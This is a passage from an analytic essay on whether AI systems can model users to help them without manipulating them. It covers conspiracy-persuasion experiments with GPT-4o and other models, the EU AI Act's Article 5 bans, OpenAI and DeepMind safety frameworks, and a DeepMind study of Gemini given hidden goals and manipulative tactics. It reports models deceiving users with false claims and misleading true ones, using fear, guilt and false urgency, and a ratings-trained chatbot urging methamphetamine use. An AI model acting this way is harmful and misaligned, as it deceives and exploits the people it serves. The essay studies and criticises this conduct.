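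The conspiracy experiments support the worry about inspectors. Participants in the first experiment rated the model's arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted a theory and 3.84 when it corrected one. They also found the model more informative, less adversarial and no more biased when it promoted a theory. Some of this is probably because they liked hearing agreement with something they half believed. Still, anyone who relied on these ratings would have preferred the model that misled participants.

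People and programs outside the conversation did better. The automated fact-checker, which could search the web, rated 22.8 percent of GPT-4o's claims as false when the model promoted conspiracy theories and 4.5 percent when it corrected them. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports similar results from a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. People trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was wrong, but verification tools could make them more skeptical.

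So the argument about inspection is a strong reason not to let the user be the only judge of a system that models them. It is a weaker reason to avoid user models altogether, because a developer can have another person or program check the system. That checker would also have to look for misleading combinations of true claims, which the fact-checker did not do.

### Misuse without materials

Costello and colleagues turned GPT-4o from a helpful persuader into a harmful one by reversing the goal in its instructions. The conversations typically lasted about five minutes, and participants wrote only about 120 words. This kind of misuse can take much less work than making a poison. Someone who designs a poison with chemistry software still has to buy the ingredients and make it, and each step gives the authorities a chance to notice.

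This distinguishes persuasion from chemistry, but not from every other capability. A model that writes useful programs can also write harmful ones, and a model that drafts letters can draft fraudulent ones. User modeling is therefore among the easier capabilities to misuse, along with programming and letter writing.

A manipulator also needs people who will listen and then act. The participants had agreed to talk to an AI. People might not agree to talk to a stranger's chatbot, but a popular companion app already has millions of willing listeners. Changing what people do may be harder than changing what they believe. In the last experiment, people wrote imaginary social media posts about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share them. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in favor of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would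 post against it rose by 22.

When models argued for the theory, the share of people who would post in favor of it rose by less than 9 percentage points with Claude, Gemini and Grok, and none of those increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they share than about what they believe. That caution would not stop someone from acting privately on a false belief, for example by refusing a vaccine.

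### Flaws that nobody can patch

AI is also getting better at finding flaws in software, and developers can sensibly respond by giving defenders access first. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected organizations that would use it to secure their own software, as the research group Epoch AI recounted in June. The head start helps because an attacker who later finds the same flaw can't use it against anyone who has installed the repair.

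A head start would help less against manipulation, because no company can send out an update that stops people from being curious about one more thing or from trusting a fluent answer. Researchers could study a bias for years and publish everything they learn, yet leave most people as easy to exploit as before.

A particular belief is easier to repair. In the first of the 2026 experiments, the corrective conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points less convinced than when they started. But few victims of a real manipulator would get such a correction. The researchers knew who had been deceived, had a transcript of every false claim and could correct the claims within minutes.

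Correcting one belief also does little to protect people from the next attempt to mislead them. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes an analysis by Stasielowicz, who found larger effects when the arguments addressed the specific beliefs being measured. Refuting myths about vaccines, for example, reduces conspiracy beliefs about vaccines but probably not about the government. The 2024 experiments found an effect of only about 3 points on theories that the conversation had not covered.

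Developers can fix the model instead. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse to promote falsehoods protects all of that chatbot's users at once. But it can't protect people from other companies' models or from versions whose safeguards someone has removed, as the researchers did with GPT-4o.

The Mythos case also shows why the dual-use objection's conclusion is wrong. Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, and Anthropic still kept the model from most people for a time. How much caution a capability deserves depends on how much harm it can do and how well others can prevent or repair that harm, regardless of how laws and companies classify it. A capability isn't safe just because many others can also be misused. Three of the four newest models in the conspiracy experiments promoted false theories when told to, and anyone who wants to mislead people can use one of those three.

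## How laws and AI companies draw the line

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to draw lines between help and manipulation before researchers have settled whether the two can be separated. The European Union's AI Act bans some harmful ways of influencing people and also bans inferring their emotions in workplaces and schools. Google DeepMind and a European code of practice treat a model's ability to manipulate as a danger in itself. OpenAI stopped doing so in 2025 and has since partly reversed that decision.

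### The same knowledge, allowed and banned

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU forbids outright, and it has applied since February 2, 2025. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. It bans a practice that meets four conditions:

1. Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
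4. The distorted behavior causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition of Article 5(1)(b) is that the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Nobody has to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that people with these vulnerabilities already have less protection against exploitation. Breaking either rule can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

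The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain both rules with examples. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But several examples show the same knowledge about a person being put to good and bad uses.

| What the system knows | Allowed | Banned if significant harm is likely |
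|---|---|---|
| A client's age or financial situation | A bank uses it to protect and support vulnerable clients | An advertiser uses it to aim predatory financial products at poor people |
| A customer's emotions | A company analyzes them openly to give better support | An advertiser infers them secretly and offers higher prices when the customer is likeliest to buy |
| How a child behaves in a game or lesson | A program uses it to help the child learn | A game uses it to time unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play |

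The EU accepts much of the claim that helping and manipulating users can rely on the same facts about them, so it regulates what systems do with those facts. The European Commission's guidelines describe a system that recognizes emotions to support people with mental disabilities in daily life, but that might also push them to buy products promising unrealistic benefits. The Commission would allow the support but ban the system from pushing those products.

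Unlike Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, the law doesn't require intent. The guidelines mention systems that learn to manipulate because human feedback rewards it, which is what happened to the therapy chatbot trained on user ratings. If a company released that chatbot, its advice to a recovering addict to take methamphetamine would probably break the law, even though nobody had told it to give such advice. Companies have a defense if the manipulation was incidental and they had taken suitable steps to prevent harm.

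Second, the law requires significant harm. The guidelines would allow a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the benefit to their health outweighs the temporary discomfort. The chatbot would probably still count as manipulative under Susser and colleagues' definition, since its influence is covert and bypasses the person's judgment. Article 5 therefore separates harmful influence from harmless influence, which is easier than separating manipulation from help.

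The law also doesn't cover a good deal of manipulation. Under the guidelines, brief and reversible effects may count for less unless they occur frequently. A companion app that delayed one goodbye by 80 seconds would probably be safe, while one that did so every time would be at greater risk. The guidelines also give a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent as an example of potentially significant harm. An advertiser who used AI to reach teenagers when they felt worthless, as the leaked Facebook document suggested was possible, would be exploiting a vulnerability of age. But if the advertisement were for face cream, for example, the authorities would still have to show that it was likely to cause significant harm.

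To enforce these rules, an authority mostly has to look at what a system does and what happens to people afterwards. It doesn't have to distinguish two kinds of thinking inside the system, which Garrabrant considered hopeless. But the Commission acknowledges that an opaque system can make it harder to link a technique to a harm.

A chatbot that mistreated only its most gullible 2 percent of users might also escape notice, because when a system affects a group, authorities normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react. The guidelines do allow authorities to consider specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalized. They also cite a consumer-law ruling that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision, so a chatbot that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements could still break the law.

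There is little evidence yet of how well any of this works. EU countries had until August 2, 2025, to choose the authorities that enforce the bans, and anyone affected can complain to them. A 2026 guide by Secure Privacy, a compliance company, still advised businesses to audit their systems before those authorities "begin enforcement actions". Until courts rule on cases, companies have to judge how much harm is significant mainly from the Commission's examples.

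### Feelings at work and at school

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to the inference itself, so an employer breaks it by using AI to infer from webcam footage whether staff are angry, even if the employer never acts on the result.

The law's stated reasons differ from Kumar and Garrabrant's. The drafters doubted that such systems are accurate, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also worried about the power employers and schools have over people. That is why a call center may use voice recognition to detect anger in customers but not in employees. Someone learning a language at home may use an app that reads their emotions, but a school may not require students to use it.

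The exception permits the same inference when it helps. For instance, a system may recognize emotions to help an employee with autism understand their colleagues. It may also measure a worker's stress if stress would be dangerous, such as when the worker handles hazardous chemicals, but the employer may not use the measurement to judge the worker's performance.

In such a workplace, the employer has a record that could show when a worker is easiest to pressure, and a rule about how the employer uses that record protects the worker. Here lawmakers restricted the use of the inference instead of banning the inference itself, because they wanted some of the help it makes possible.

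In other cases, lawmakers banned helpful uses along with harmful ones. The European Commission narrowly interprets the medical exception to the EU's ban on workplace emotion recognition. It limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and would not allow a system that looks for burnout or depression among employees. Some employers would use such a system to lighten a struggling worker's load and others to decide whom to dismiss, but the law doesn't try to distinguish between them. This gives some support to the claim that the two kinds of modeling can't be separated, although it shows only that lawmakers thought the distinction too risky to rely on. They also doubted the systems' accuracy.

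As the Commission reads it, the ban also doesn't cover inferring emotions from the content of written text, which is the kind of inference chatbots make most often. The article refers simply to inferring "emotions of a natural person", but the Commission limits it to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, gestures and typing rhythm. An AI tutor that a school requires is therefore not allowed to infer frustration from a pupil's face, but it can do so when the pupil types that they feel stupid.

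This suits anyone who wants a considerate tutor, but it also means the rule would not have prevented ChatGPT from recording that a user feared failure or felt lonely, even if the user had written about this at work. Other laws, including data protection laws, still apply to such records.

### Should companies track persuasion?

AI companies publish frameworks that specify which abilities they will test their most advanced models for, and what safeguards those abilities require. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025.

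OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a risk should be tracked if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The announcement doesn't specify which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. It says OpenAI will handle persuasion by other means, including its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This approach is close to what the dual-use objection recommends.

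Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake given "the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even among the abilities OpenAI intended to research further. A safety researcher at another organization defended the decision to Fortune, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

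The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from 2025, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. OpenAI then returned to harmful manipulation in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to meet the code and a Californian law. The framework covers the same four risks.

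OpenAI, though, treats harmful manipulation differently from the other three categories. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for those three and divides each into three tiers of capability. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and describes its approach there as "exploratory". It believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

The Preparedness Framework has remained OpenAI's main safety policy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was writing a new version, but the reason was a model's hacking ability. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. So manipulation was back on one of OpenAI's lists, but OpenAI had set no level of ability that would trigger stronger safeguards.

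In 2025, DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework as a "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm without further precautions. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the aim is to track models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in direct conversations. King still called the threshold exploratory in March 2026.

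OpenAI and DeepMind are partly worried about different kinds of harmful manipulation. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, in which a propagandist uses a model as a tool. DeepMind's threshold concerns a model that manipulates the person it is talking to. Monitoring makes more sense for campaigns, because a company may be able to see many accounts spreading the same message, but the company could easily miss a chatbot that pleads with one lonely user to stay. The inseparability claim is about systems that model the people they serve, so DeepMind's threshold is much more relevant to it.

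A company can set a threshold for manipulation and still accept that the ability has good uses, just as OpenAI tracks biological and hacking abilities that it describes as dual-use. But by setting one, the company treats manipulation as more than an ordinary dual-use risk, the kind it could leave to its terms of service until somebody breaks them. It has to look for the ability before release, when it can still add safeguards or withhold the model.

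### Trying to manipulate people and succeeding

OpenAI wants the risks it tracks to be measurable, and DeepMind has tried to show that harmful manipulation is. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could influence what people thought about a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

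In the American version of the investment task, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with Gemini for at least five exchanges, and divided the money again. They then received a $1 bonus, which they believed they could either keep or invest in the strategy they had chosen. The funds were invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

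The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

- **Told to manipulate:** Gemini had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Given only the goal:** Gemini had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **No AI:** People read a set of cards that favored one side.

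The researchers measured attempts at manipulation separately from success. They had another language model search Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They used it only on the conversations about public policy, the subject on which they had checked its accuracy. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when they instructed Gemini to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when they gave it only the goal.

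The researchers measured success by how often people became more convinced of a view, switched sides, or agreed to act or spend money, compared with people who had read the cards. More frequent manipulation attempts did not reliably bring more success. On public policy, Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to as when given only the goal, but it did not change people's beliefs or behavior significantly more often. Both versions did better than the cards.

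On investments, the instructions to manipulate helped Gemini strengthen people's existing views but did not significantly change how often people switched sides or staked their bonus. Health was the only subject where the instructions made people switch sides more often. Gemini was least effective on health overall, and when it had only the goal, it strengthened people's views on health less than the cards did.

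Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where Gemini used them, and more likely to be persuaded where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting.

The measure of success also counts honest persuasion. Someone who moved money into the stable fund after a sound explanation of its advantages would count the same as someone whom Gemini had frightened into it. The comparison with the cards therefore mainly shows that a conversation can be more persuasive than a page of arguments. Comparing the two versions of Gemini is a better test of manipulation, and in most cases their results did not differ significantly.

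DeepMind and the EU would judge a failed attempt at manipulation differently. Akbulut and colleagues count any attempt as a harm because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide for themselves, whereas Article 5 applies only if the manipulation has caused significant harm or is likely to. DeepMind's approach is more practical for testing a model before release, because developers can find attempts by reading transcripts. Finding out whether those attempts work requires experiments on people, and researchers can't ethically cause the significant harm that Article 5 covers.

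In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India responded significantly differently from people in Britain or the United States, so a company that tested its model only on Americans could misjudge the risk elsewhere.

These studies are most relevant to the dual-use objection. They suggest that a developer can test for manipulation at least roughly before release, which removes one reason for leaving manipulation out of a safety framework. But the studies didn't vary how much information Gemini had about each person, and Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalized manipulation of vulnerable people to future research. A model that is bad at manipulating strangers in these tests could do much better with a record of a user's fears and debts.
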